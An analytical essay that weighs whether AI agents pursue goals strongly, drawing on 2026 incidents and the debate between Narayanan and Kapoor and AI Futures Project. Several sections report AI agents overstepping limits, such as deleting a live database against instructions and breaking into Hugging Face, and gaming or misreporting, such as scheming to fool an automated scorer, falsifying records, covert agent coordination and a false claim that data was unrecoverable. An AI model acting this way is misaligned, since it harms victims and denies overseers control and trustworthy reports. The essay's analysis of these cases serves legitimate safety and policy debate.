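Kwa and colleagues also read a sample of failed runs from an older and a newer model. The newer model was much better at using tools and at adapting after a mistake, while the older one tended to repeat the action that had failed. Such recovery contradicts Ord's assumption that a single error ruins a task. Changing methods after a setback is also one of the better outward signs that an agent is pursuing a goal. Agents still struggled when they had no feedback on whether they were on the right track, or when they had to find information they hadn't been given.

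## Do the 2026 incidents show agents pursuing goals strongly?

Trying another method after being blocked is useful if a person would approve of the new method, but dangerous if the obstacle is a rule. Since 2025, several agents have broken explicit rules during tasks, and these cases are the main evidence against the claim that today's agents pursue goals weakly. The strength of that evidence depends on the records the agents left.

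### A deleted database

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, an investor who runs the software community SaaStr, was building an application with Replit's coding agent. He had told the agent to change nothing without his permission. It deleted his live database anyway, which held records on more than 1,200 executives, and then wrongly told him he could not get the data back. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and announced that the company would separate test databases from live ones.

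The agent may have been a brittle tool that issued a destructive command where a careful programmer would have stopped, with a sentence in a long conversation as the only safeguard. It may instead have put finishing its job above following a rule. Lemkin's published exchanges with the agent fit both readings. When he asked for an explanation, it replied that it had panicked after seeing empty query results, but a language model writes such an account afterwards, and the account may have little to do with what produced the command.

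To choose between the readings, an observer would want to know whether the agent took the rule into account when breaking it, and whether it found another way when blocked. The observer can't determine either from one bad command. Replit didn't need to know, because its remedy would have worked in either case.

### From an impossible task to a break-in

The break-in at Hugging Face a year later is much better documented. OpenAI published a technical report in August 2026, on the same day as METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). For METR's report, two METR employees and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI. They had about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' reasoning.

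OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill in which each agent must break into software through one specified weakness and retrieve hidden data, the flag, as proof. The instructions warned agents that any other route would count as failure. The test's authors estimate that 30–40% of the targets cannot be broken into in the specified way, which means many agents had an impossible task, though nobody intended this.

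Similar behavior had already appeared in training. On 8 May, according to OpenAI, an agent without internet access received a spreadsheet task that required online files. After reasoning for a long time, it tried and failed to break into one of its few tools, an internal service that supplies software packages. Four days later, another agent left a note in the same service asking whether anyone had a file it needed. Other agents found and answered such notes, and by the end of May they had a working message board and a way onto the internet.

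In early July the agents' traffic overloaded the service. OpenAI replaced it, which wiped the board. OpenAI also fixed some flaws and restarted the tests on 7 July. By the next day agents had found new ways to leave messages. Most of the agents ran on an internal research model that had been in training while the earlier board existed, so they may have learned there that looking for other agents is useful.

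Three hours after the first message on the main board, 53 agents had posted more than a thousand messages. By 13 July about 1,200 agents had sent over 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 had joined the attack on Hugging Face. METR reports that the agents divided up the work. One agent concluded that its task was impossible and passed its notes to a newcomer with the same task and a much larger remaining budget. The newcomer sent out hundreds of assignments, about a tenth of all the assignments on the board while it was active. Nine of 30 agents that METR picked at random had received work that traced back to the newcomer. The agents also developed conventions for claiming a job or asking others to stop, though they still duplicated work and got into conflicts.

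Sumner's translation of Bun also involved many model runs on one project, but he supplied the plan and corrected the process. Nobody did that here. The project continued after individual runs ended because the agents had posted its aims and findings on the board.

On 10 July an agent found Hugging Face users' login credentials exposed online and posted them. Early attempts to reach private data mostly failed. The next day agents found flaws that gave them access to Hugging Face's own systems, and hundreds dropped other work to join in. Pixel Envy's *Hugging Face Publishes a Technical Writeup of the OpenAI Autonomous Exploit* quotes Hugging Face's account, which describes about two and a half days inside its infrastructure and some 17,600 actions that the company could reconstruct.

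Most of the leading agents stopped at the same moment early on 12 July, and METR could not establish why. Hugging Face shut out the rest on 13 July. Some of the agents it shut out then waited for their access to return.

### What the agents were after

OpenAI reports that agents expected Hugging Face to hold material relevant to their tasks, including solutions. METR concludes, more specifically, that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked, and much less to find the answers.

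Greenblatt (2026), the Redwood member of the team, says in the short summary *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that the agents took four hours to develop a cheat that got them the answer to every task. But they had read the paper that introduced ExploitGym and inferred that the scorer would check their transcripts and reject any flag obtained the wrong way. So they spent days looking for ways to make a cheat look legitimate. They tried to swap the target programs for easier ones, interfere with the scoring, and falsify their own records.

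OpenAI had never set up that check. The agents could have submitted their flags on the first night and received full marks.

The agent kept the same aim through several failed approaches, but a false belief about the scorer made nearly all its effort pointless. The transcripts let us separate the agent's aim from its competence fairly well, which nobody could do in the Replit case, and the agent looks more persistent than competent.

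According to METR, agents recognised that attacking Hugging Face was out of scope and unethical, but joined because they thought it would help the board's research and because they were generally inclined to help their peers. At least one declined. In the LessWrong discussion of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*, a reader quotes a passage of the report about an agent that judged another's conduct malicious and stayed out.

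The agent that had sent out hundreds of assignments did not lead the attack, but it assigned some of the work and seems to have treated the attack as a means to an end. It hoped that Hugging Face's systems might be connected to the machines that ran the test's targets. When other agents looked and found no connection, it appeared to lose interest, as one would expect if it pursued subgoals only while they served its goal. The small model in Arghal and colleagues' grids, by contrast, picked up keys it had no use for. But METR adds that the agent's transcript ends soon afterwards, so it may just have run out of budget.

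Some of the agents' conduct is hard to explain as single-minded pursuit of their own scores. Agents volunteered for experiments that were likely to ruin their chances on their own task but would give the others information. Recruiters looked for agents with little budget left and pressured them, sometimes by pointing out that they had already spoiled their chances and had nothing to lose. The agents may have adopted a shared goal, or they may just have been inclined to agree to requests, like the shop agent that gave a discount to whoever asked. One researcher remarked that OpenAI had trained agents to collaborate in certain cases, but METR's remit did not include finding out whether that training caused this behavior. If it did, the group's steadiness depended partly on how easily its members could be persuaded.

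### Test conditions

People set the task, and no agent chose to attack Hugging Face for reasons unconnected with passing ExploitGym. OpenAI calls the conduct a by-product of trying to solve the test, but its shorter summary also says the actions were misaligned with the goals of the assigned tasks. Both descriptions can be true if the agents were pursuing a passing score, which OpenAI had meant only as a measure of hacking skill.

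OpenAI had also switched off the software that blocks dangerous cyber activity in its products, because it wanted to measure what the models could do at full strength. METR thinks this software would probably have stopped many of the agents' actions. That matters a great deal for how dangerous the same models are in commercial use, but much less for whether they pursue goals strongly, because a filter outside the model limits what an agent can do but doesn't change its goal.

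The choice of model is a more serious limit on what the case shows about commercial agents. Roughly 95% of the agents involved ran on the internal research model, which OpenAI did not intend to release. It appears in METR's report as the "highly-persistent internal model". METR understands that nobody built it to demonstrate dangerous behaviour, but it was unusual by OpenAI's own description. The other 5% ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells.

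Only a small minority of agents took part. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands, so even if that means only 20,000, the 1,200 on the message board were 6% of them. But METR followed 533 agents that were using the board for at least four hours before the attack began, and over 90% of them quickly joined the attack, some perhaps briefly. The overall share therefore seems to have been low more because few agents came across the board, or had a reason to look for it, than because few were willing to take part. The transcripts cover only agents that had used the board, though, so we can't tell from them how many others noticed it and left it alone.

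Impossible tasks made the agents more likely to cheat. This matters even if the test was faulty, because ordinary work contains impossible tasks too. Customers ask for refunds on orders that don't exist, and managers ask for reports based on files that nobody kept. An agent that responds by looking for a way round its restrictions is a problem for its owner.

METR's counts of messages and agents are more reliable than its account of the agents' motives. The transcripts were far too long for three people to read, so METR relied on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack. METR found that these agents made errors, tended to adopt the point of view of the agent they were reading about, and might have exaggerated how impressive the coordination was. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the report, though METR says the removals did not affect its conclusions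 except where noted.

### Other cases in 2026

On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured tests, Anadolu Agency reported. If a faulty setting connects a test to the real internet, an agent may attack a real company believing it is part of the exercise. Such a breach is good evidence of skill and persistence, but without access to the agents' reasoning, it is poor evidence that they would knowingly break a rule to reach a goal.

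The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, counted 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs, so about 8% of runs had at least one. Companies run agents many times, and if each run independently carried the same 8% chance, ten runs would produce at least one unsanctioned action 57% of the time. But the institute's runs were cyber tests, and there is no reason to expect the same rate from an agent that books flights.

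In September OpenAI shelved the planned October public release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to a Wall Street Journal report carried by Reuters. As in the Replit case, the model may have overstepped because it lost track of what its user permitted, or because it kept track and went ahead anyway.

That month OpenAI also disclosed six more instances of unexpected or concerning behaviour, according to The Indian Express' *How ‘rogue’ AI agents became a ‘warning shot’ about humans losing control*. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR had already documented dozens of incidents across all the major AI companies. These lists show that the conduct is not limited to one laboratory, but we can learn little from them about how common it is without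 knowing how many runs had no incident. METR wants companies to log incidents systematically and to investigate what "motives" lay behind the most serious ones and how training produced those motives.

### How the sceptics read the incidents

Many sceptics answered that the incidents were about the company's conduct. Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *Don’t Let ‘Misaligned’ and ‘Rogue’ Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*, argue that a model's outputs reflect no intent, knowledge or agency of its own, and result from human decisions. They describe 64 days of failures at OpenAI. An internal team saw message-board activity and forbidden internet access on 26 May and shut nothing down. A month later a monitoring tool raised an alert, and the staff on call advised that the test could continue. OpenAI restarted its tests two days after discovering that agents had taken administrator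 control of an internal service. It found the last copy of the research model still running on 29 July.

This is a strong case for negligence, but it is weak evidence against agency. After OpenAI wiped the agents' message board, METR found agents exchanging messages again within a day of the first new test runs. A company can be negligent even if its agents pursue goals strongly, just as a guard dog's owner is liable for a bite even though the dog chased the person. Nguyen and colleagues also say there is no evidence that the agents could not be controlled. That may be right, and it supports the sceptics' view that control depends on what companies do, but it is not evidence of how strongly the agents pursued their aim.

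Others suspect that the companies welcome the publicity. In AI Now Institute's *What really happened when OpenAI bots escaped a cybersecurity test*, Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer, calls talk of autonomy or intent a convenient framing because it absolves the company and makes its models look powerful. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, told the Hindustan Times in *‘Primarily a PR story’* that OpenAI has been sending the same message since it held back its GPT-2 model in 2019. The companies do have this incentive, but Hugging Face, which had no obvious interest in advertising OpenAI's models, reconstructed thousands of the agents' actions from its own side of the attack.

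Other critics reject the word "rogue" but describe something close to strong goal pursuit. "It was asked to do something, and it did it," the cybersecurity professor Alan Woodward told Stokel-Walker (2026) in *The real danger in OpenAI’s Hugging Face hack*, adding that the agent's way out was to cheat. Oli Buckley, another cybersecurity professor, denied that the AI "wanted" to hack anything and blamed a test that people had built to reward achieving an objective, in an interview that Haggstrom criticises in *Going rogue*. Adrien Carreira of Hugging Face told Fortune (2026) that the agent was not trying to break things and was mapping out what it could do. All three deny malice or rebellion, but an agent can pursue goals coherently without either.

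Foundation for American Innovation's *On the Loose* (2026) accepts the word "rogue" but points out that the agents never copied themselves out of OpenAI's computers. They did collect login credentials, administrator rights and better internet access, which would help with almost any plan. This resembles, on a small scale, the step in Carlsmith's argument from having an objective to seeking power. But the agents sought the access for a test that would be over within days, and METR's account contains no plan that extended past the test.

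Kapoor and Narayanan do not deny that the agents pursued an aim. In their September essay for AI as Normal Technology, they draw lessons from both an alignment failure and a security failure, but call the incidents primarily a security story. They disagree with what they describe as the AI safety community's assumption that a rogue agent is inherently catastrophic because there is no limit to what it might do. They would rather identify particular dangers, such as cyberattacks or biological weapons, and build defences against each. On this view, an agent with strong goals is dangerous to the extent that those defences are missing.

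Their claim that such agents are still incompetent at hiding their traces needs a qualification. In the cases METR saw, agents that reasoned about altering their records were trying to deceive the automated scorer, never a person. At least a fifth of them expressed interest in doing so, and about 7% of the transcripts contained faked actions, all of them small tests. They showed no interest in disguising their reasoning, which is how investigators learned so much. They did try for days to erase earlier records and, as far as METR could tell, failed, which is some evidence of incompetence. But since they were not trying to hide from people, their behavior is little evidence of how well they could do it. Despite alerts in June and July, OpenAI did not detect the suspicious activity that led it to the break-in until 19 July, six days after Hugging Face had shut the agents out and three days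 after Hugging Face had announced the breach.

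## Does unreliability show that an agent's goals are weak?

The agents that broke into Hugging Face worked for days towards a passing score while misjudging how to get one. An agent can evidently be both persistent and badly mistaken, which counts against inferring weak goals from failed tasks. That inference assumes that a system which held a goal steadily, and used its abilities to reach it, would not fail so erratically. Sceptics rarely argue for this assumption, but one influential account of what goals are gives it some support.

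### Goals as a way of predicting behaviour

The philosopher Daniel Dennett thought that we can test whether something has goals by seeing whether assuming so helps to predict its behaviour. In *The Intentional Stance* (1987) he distinguished three ways of predicting what an object will do. People can use its physics, as when they work out where a falling stone will land. They can use its design, as when they expect an alarm clock to ring at seven because someone built it to. Or they can take what Dennett called the intentional stance, which means treating it as a rational agent, working out what it ought to believe and want in its position, and expecting it to act accordingly. If this third method reliably predicts something's behaviour across many situations, then on his account it has beliefs and desires, and there is nothing further to discover about whether it really has them.

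Unpredictability therefore does count against an agent having goals. If a refund agent returns Davis's money on Monday, cancels her order on Tuesday and edits her address on Wednesday, assuming that it wants to settle her refund does little to help predict what it will do next.

How much an agent's errors count against its having a goal depends on how well an observer could predict its actions without assuming that goal. Suppose the agent could call any of eight tools at each step. An observer who knows nothing about its purpose would guess the next call correctly 12.5% of the time. One who assumes it is trying to settle a refund might be right 70% of the time. The 30% of wrong predictions show that the agent doesn't pursue that goal perfectly, but the predictions are still more than five times as accurate as guessing.

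Dennett's 1991 paper "Real Patterns" addresses this kind of error. It contains six pictures of the same barcode-like pattern with different amounts of random noise. The bars are obvious in some pictures and invisible in the noisiest. Dennett argued that a pattern is real if it allows a shorter description of the picture than a list of every dot, even when the description gets some dots wrong. He saw goals as patterns of this kind in behaviour.

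Someone who assumes that an agent has a goal may also predict its attempts much better than its results. A weak chess player loses to a grandmaster almost every time, but an onlooker who assumes that she wants to win can predict that she will move her queen when she sees a threat to it. When a refund agent's search fails, an observer can predict any repeats that the scaffold's code produces without assuming a goal, but a change of method is easier to predict by assuming one. Kwa and colleagues saw more of this adaptation in the newer of the two models whose failed runs they read, so an agent can become easier to describe in terms of goals while it is still failing.

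Not all philosophers accept prediction as the test. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, summarise a view on which agency requires mental states, such as beliefs and desires, that cause the action. They also describe a hierarchical view, on which people have a kind of agency that dogs lack because people can reflect on their desires. A person may disapprove of her own stress eating and make a rule against it, whereas a dog simply eats when it is hungry. A record of failed refunds is little evidence of whether an AI agent meets either requirement.

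### Smokers, lions and thermostats

People are inconsistent and still have goals. Someone who wants to give up smoking may relapse five times, and her friends will usually conclude that quitting is hard, or that she also wants a cigarette. Skilled professionals also look erratic by the measures researchers apply to AI. In Hamilton's analysis of METR's data, success declined more gradually with task length for people than for most models, so people failed more of the short tasks than one would expect from their results on long ones. Part of this pattern comes from differences between the people METR hired, but weak pursuit of the task is not the obvious explanation for any of it.

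Sceptics can reply that people make different mistakes from AI agents. *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, published in Asterisk in November 2025, gives an example. Narayanan and Kapoor produced it with three of the people who wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI systems automate AI research and soon become superintelligent. They note that a human travel agent may book an inconvenient flight to Paris but will not book London by accident. An AI agent, they thought, might still get distracted on the airline's website in 2029, fail to book anything and then claim that it had.

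According to this reply, failures bear on an agent's goals when the agent neither notices nor tries to repair them. Many failures are not of this kind, and a success rate counts both kinds together. Even the false claim is ambiguous evidence of weak goals, because an agent that had learned to satisfy whoever grades it would have a reason to make such a claim.

An agent can also fail because it lacks skill. Lions fail to catch most of the animals they chase, but we don't conclude that they aren't trying. Everitt and colleagues use the same idea in their measure of goal-directedness.

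Sceptics could make a stronger case than they usually do by pointing out that some skills are part of pursuing a goal, including remembering it, noticing that a step has failed and choosing what to do next. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel write that the limited memory of many language models severely restricts their ability to pursue long-term goals. If an agent forgets what it was doing, it makes little sense to say that it has the goal and merely lacks the skill. The shop agent in Anthropic's office sold metal cubes at a loss without knowing what they had cost, and a lack of skill explains that mistake without casting doubt on its goal. Lack of skill is a less convincing explanation for why the agent brought back discounts it had just decided to abolish.

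Sceptics can add that if every failure is blamed on missing skill, no record of an agent's performance could ever show that its goals are weak. Testing the component skills separately, as Everitt and colleagues did, avoids this problem. But the models they tested date from early 2025 or before, and nobody has published a comparable test of the agents that companies now sell.

An AI product may stay on task even if its model drifts when left alone, because a scaffold can keep the model working toward its goal. OpenAI's scaffold, for example, kept GPT-5.6 Sol working on its research question until the money ran out.

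Sceptics reply that the steadiness then comes from the scaffold, which people wrote and can switch off. That supports the view of AI as a controllable tool, but it does not show that agents pursue goals weakly, because customers buy and run the whole system, including the scaffold. People also don't always build the scaffold. The agents on OpenAI's message board made their own substitute, which kept the project going after individual runs had ended.

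The thermostat is the weakest of the four objections. It shows only that reliability is not enough for strong agency, since it keeps a room at 20 degrees more reliably than any agent handles refunds, and hardly anyone would call it a strong agent. The sceptics assume the converse, that strong agency brings reliability, and the lion is a better counterexample to that. The thermostat does show that reliability depends heavily on how easy the job is, because it makes only one comparison and has very little to get wrong.

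### Four dimensions of agency

Thermostats, lions and refund agents differ in several ways, so there may be no single answer to which has the most agency. Kasirzadeh, of Carnegie Mellon University, and Gabriel, of Google DeepMind, split agency into four dimensions and rate systems from 0 to 5 on each. Their account does not require an agent to have humanlike mental states.

Autonomy is the ability to act without outside direction. Efficacy is the ability to perceive and change an environment. It depends on how much the system can change and where it acts, so a system with slight influence over the physical world rates 3, the same as one with complete control of a simulation. Goal complexity is how far a system can break an aim into subgoals, order them and balance them. Generality is the range of tasks a system can do.

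| System | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Waymo self-driving car | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

The Waymo car has more autonomy and efficacy than Claude but less generality. AlphaGo has more autonomy than ChatGPT-3.5 but ranks lower on every other dimension. Which system in each pair has more agency overall depends on how much weight we give each dimension.

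Unreliability affects some of these ratings more than others. If a shop makes a clerk approve each refund because the agent makes mistakes, the agent's autonomy is about 3, the level at which a system relies on people for critical decisions. If the shop drops the approvals for ordinary refunds, the rating rises to 4, although the model is the same. Errors don't lower efficacy, because an agent that wipes the wrong database changes the world as much as one that wipes the right one. Goal complexity is more sensitive to errors, because one measure Kasirzadeh and Gabriel suggest for it is the length of the tasks a system can reliably perform.

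None of the four dimensions measures how firmly a system holds a goal. Claude 3.5 Sonnet is rated the same as the Waymo car on goal complexity, but it was one of the two models that drifted most from their goal in Arike and colleagues' simulated fund when the instructions simply stated that goal. An agent can therefore handle complicated goals and still be easily diverted from them.

The researchers based the ratings on their own judgment, and they say the field still needs ways to measure the dimensions consistently. The scheme also fits some commercial agents awkwardly. Its middle category of environment covers systems that affect the world only through people, so a coding agent that deletes a live database by itself has no obvious category.

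The choice of definition matters even more. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel compare seven definitions from computer science. One from 2023 describes agentic AI systems as taking actions that "consistently contribute towards achieving goals over an extended period of time", so erratic failure counts against agency by definition. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's 1995 textbook defines an agent as anything that perceives its environment and acts on it, so even a very unreliable refund agent qualifies. A sceptic who relies on the 2023 definition has a sound argument, but it doesn't show whether the system could be dangerous.

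### From weak agents now to low risk later

Even if today's agents pursue goals weakly, danger from AI systems' goals is remote only if that weakness lasts, or at least fades slowly enough for people to respond.

*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025), the main published reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, accepts part of this reasoning. In it, AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, grants that ordinary methods of control might work indefinitely if AI stayed "minimally-intelligent and unagentic", but doubts that it will. If control is easy because agency is weak, evidence that agency is growing stronger should worry the sceptics too.

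Customers also have good reason to want this weakness fixed. An agent that forgets its instructions, gives up early or grants discounts to anyone who asks is a bad product, and developers who fix those faults will make agents that hold their goals better. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel point out that adding memory or tools to the same underlying model can change its profile sharply, so a finding about last year's agent may no longer apply after its scaffold is updated.

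Narayanan's own account of progress suggests the same conclusion. In the Seoul keynote published by AI as Normal Technology, he argues that AI improves fastest at tasks whose results are easy to verify, and he expects systems that improve themselves to gain more in speed and efficiency than in creativity. Whether an agent finished an assigned task is often easy to verify, so persistence seems closer to the tasks where AI improves fastest than to creativity. He also says that his framework holds only until some discontinuity, such as AI systems that build their own successors, makes future effects unlike past ones.

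In the joint statement, all the authors said it would not greatly surprise them if AI still could not reliably book a flight at the end of 2029. But three of them had median dates of 2030, 2033 and 2035 for AI that can do virtually everything people do, faster and more cheaply. The two camps therefore disagree about how long the flaws will last, not about whether agents have them. The *AI 2027* authors thought the flaws would plausibly disappear within five years and probably within ten, while Narayanan and Kapoor expected this to take much longer.

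The statement also described AI before that point as mostly a tool, unable to operate autonomously for long periods. Eight months later, agents at OpenAI kept a joint project going for days against their instructions. Days may not count as a long period in the statement's sense, but neither camp had led its readers to expect this.

Weak agents can also do harm without any steady aim, which Hägele and colleagues compare to industrial accidents. The original essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute mentions a precedent, the Flash Crash of 2010, when share prices plunged and recovered within minutes. Automated high-frequency trading is thought to have played a part, though the trading programs need not have aimed to cause a crash. Regulators responded with new circuit breakers.

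Accidents of this kind become more frequent as agents are used more. If agents complete a million runs a day and each run has a one-in-100,000 chance of wiping a customer's data, about ten customers lose their data every day. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine a much larger accident, in which an agent that controls almost every consumer device misbehaves and causes catastrophic data loss. They consider such a concentration of power a bigger problem than the accident itself, so they recommend spreading control among many companies and users.

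The strength of a goal matters more when something stands in the agent's way. Suppose a safeguard against unauthorised payments has flaws, and each attempt has a 1% chance of finding one. An erratic agent that blunders into the safeguard once has a 1% chance of getting through, while an agent that makes 100 different, independent attempts has a 63% chance (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). Weak goals therefore reduce the danger from repeated attempts, but they do little to prevent harm that needs only one bad command. Unreliable agents may be unsafe even if danger from AI goals is remote.

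### Do errors keep AI out of important work?

Narayanan and Kapoor expect organisations to trust AI with consequential decisions only after it has performed reliably on less important ones. AI Futures Project replies that the most aggressive users determine how quickly AI is adopted. Hospitals have been slow to buy approved prediction tools, but the group cites a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, mostly without any institution deciding that they should. It adds that a chatbot built into a very influential website once spent hours calling itself "MechaHitler", and that millions of people resumed asking it factual questions when it returned.

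These examples show that people use AI for important matters despite its errors. They are weaker evidence that people let it handle those matters unsupervised, since a doctor who asks a chatbot to look for flaws in a treatment plan still decides on the treatment. Narayanan would call that collaboration. But the doctors skipped the institutional trials that were supposed to filter out bad systems, and an agent's owner could skip them just as easily.

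In its reply, AI Futures Project also disputes the comparison with self-driving cars that Narayanan and Kapoor use to explain why the capability-reliability gap closes slowly. It argues that teenagers learn to drive in a few months, so the amount of experience a learner needs is not fixed, and future systems may need far less. That is a fair objection to assuming that agents must improve as slowly as self-driving cars did, but it does not show when an agent will be able to learn a shop's refund rules from a handful of examples.

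Narayanan and Kapoor also contrast catastrophic misalignment, which they consider a speculative risk, with nuclear war. AI Futures Project rejects this contrast, arguing that forecasters cannot attach an objective probability to nuclear war either. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the middle half of estimates for a nuclear war before 2050 ran from 16% to 40%, and two sets of skilled forecasters once differed tenfold on the yearly risk of dying in one. AI Futures Project compares sceptics about AI risk to people who, in early March 2020, thought a pandemic was too speculative to prepare for.

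The comparison with nuclear war shows that the distinction is a matter of degree. Narayanan and Kapoor can still say that the degree is large, since they note that estimates of AI risk often differ by orders of magnitude and that neither past cases nor a precise model can settle them. The pandemic example is less persuasive as an argument about probability, because other alarms came to nothing. AI Futures Project acknowledges this and asks only that people not treat great uncertainty as safety.

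Other critics use AI's unpredictability as an argument against the sceptics. Prospect's *Artificial intelligence isn’t magic. It’s just weird* (2025) objects that AI is "far more unknowable" than electricity or the internet. The journalist Derek Thompson agrees with Narayanan and Kapoor that AI's economic effects will be slow, but he thinks its risks are abnormal, partly because developers do not know in advance what a new model will be able to do. Some readers therefore take erratic behaviour as evidence of weak agency and others take it as evidence of danger, but it is better evidence that nobody can yet predict these systems well.

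### Where each side would put its effort

The two camps agree on more precautions than their reputations suggest. Their joint statement calls alignment unsolved and advises people to treat every AI system as possibly misaligned. It opposes giving AI autonomous control of critical systems such as data centres or nuclear weapons. It also calls for independent audits, better protection for whistleblowers, and government monitoring for rapid AI progress in secret. The camps differ over which defences would still work against much more capable systems.

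| | Narayanan and Kapoor | AI Futures Project |
|---|---|---|
| Control of AI from outside | The main defence, and the better use of extra money | A stopgap that buys time while AI is near human level |
| Alignment research | Helpful, but nobody should rely on it | Essential before AI becomes much more capable than people |
| Where to concentrate | Deployment, where society has most leverage | AI laboratories, which will be first to use their own systems to speed up research |
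| Uncertain catastrophic risks | Reduce the uncertainty and build general resilience | Act now on the best available guess |

AI Futures Project explains its preference for alignment with a joke by the computer scientist James Mickens: a good password will probably protect you unless your enemy is Mossad, the Israeli intelligence agency, in which case you will lose whatever you do. The group likens Narayanan and Kapoor's plan to relying on encrypted web pages, and its own to making sure that Mossad doesn't want to kill you. It adds that intelligence agencies never stop checking whether their own staff are spies. The analogy assumes a highly capable and determined opponent, which is what the two sides dispute. It also slightly understates the strength of Narayanan and Kapoor's plan, which recommends several layers of defence and accepts that some will fail.

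Narayanan and Kapoor's alternative is resilience, the capacity to absorb harm and recover from it. Some of the measures they propose, such as early warning systems, accident reporting and more technical expertise in government, would help whatever AI turns out to be. Others involve a trade-off. Making powerful models widely available, rather than keeping them in a few hands, helps defenders and prevents monopolies, but they concede that it could make a superintelligent system harder to contain. They recommend going ahead cautiously with wide availability and staying ready to change course.

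They developed this in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (Knight First Amendment Institute, May 2026), a reply to Thompson's argument that AI's dangers justify restricting what companies may release. They argue that an intervention is more extraordinary, and needs a stronger justification, the more it has of three features: it acts on anticipated instead of demonstrated harm, it burdens people who are not directly responsible, and it bypasses normal lawmaking.

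Kapoor and Narayanan's main practical objection is that restrictions on AI would be hard to enforce. Controls on nuclear weapons work partly because bombs need enriched uranium, which is hard to get. AI has no equivalent, and they think rivals can match the leading models within months. Lasting restrictions would have to cover openly published models, then paid access, and perhaps research itself. They also give examples of governments overreaching with earlier technologies. In 1995 a US senator proposed making it a crime to publish bomb-making instructions on the internet, and the government tried for years to limit strong encryption, which later made online banking possible.

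They would rather pay for security testing in hospitals, schools and power grids, reward people who report software flaws, and screen orders for synthetic DNA. They accept that delaying a release by a few months for voluntary testing can still be useful if defenders use the time. They also admit that resilience is hard to put into practice because it needs legislation, money and cooperation between agencies, which they say the US government is bad at, while a president acting alone can restrict a handful of companies.

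None of this depends on agents being unreliable or having weak goals, because Thompson's worry and their answer to it are mainly about people who misuse AI. They note that an attacker does not have to wait for organisations to adopt anything. The Hugging Face break-in came two months later and involved no malicious user. It offers some support for resilience, since Hugging Face shut the agents out before OpenAI had noticed them. But the agents had been inside for days by then, and a target with weaker defences might have done worse.

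Restricting the release of models would not have prevented that attack either, because nearly all the agents involved ran on a model that OpenAI did not intend to release. A rule requiring companies to isolate such tests properly might have prevented it. By Kapoor and Narayanan's three features, this would be a fairly ordinary rule if a legislature passed it now, since the harm has already happened and the burden would fall on the companies responsible. Both camps already support independent audits, transparency requirements and legal protection for safety researchers. As of May, Kapoor and Narayanan had seen no concrete federal action on any of these.
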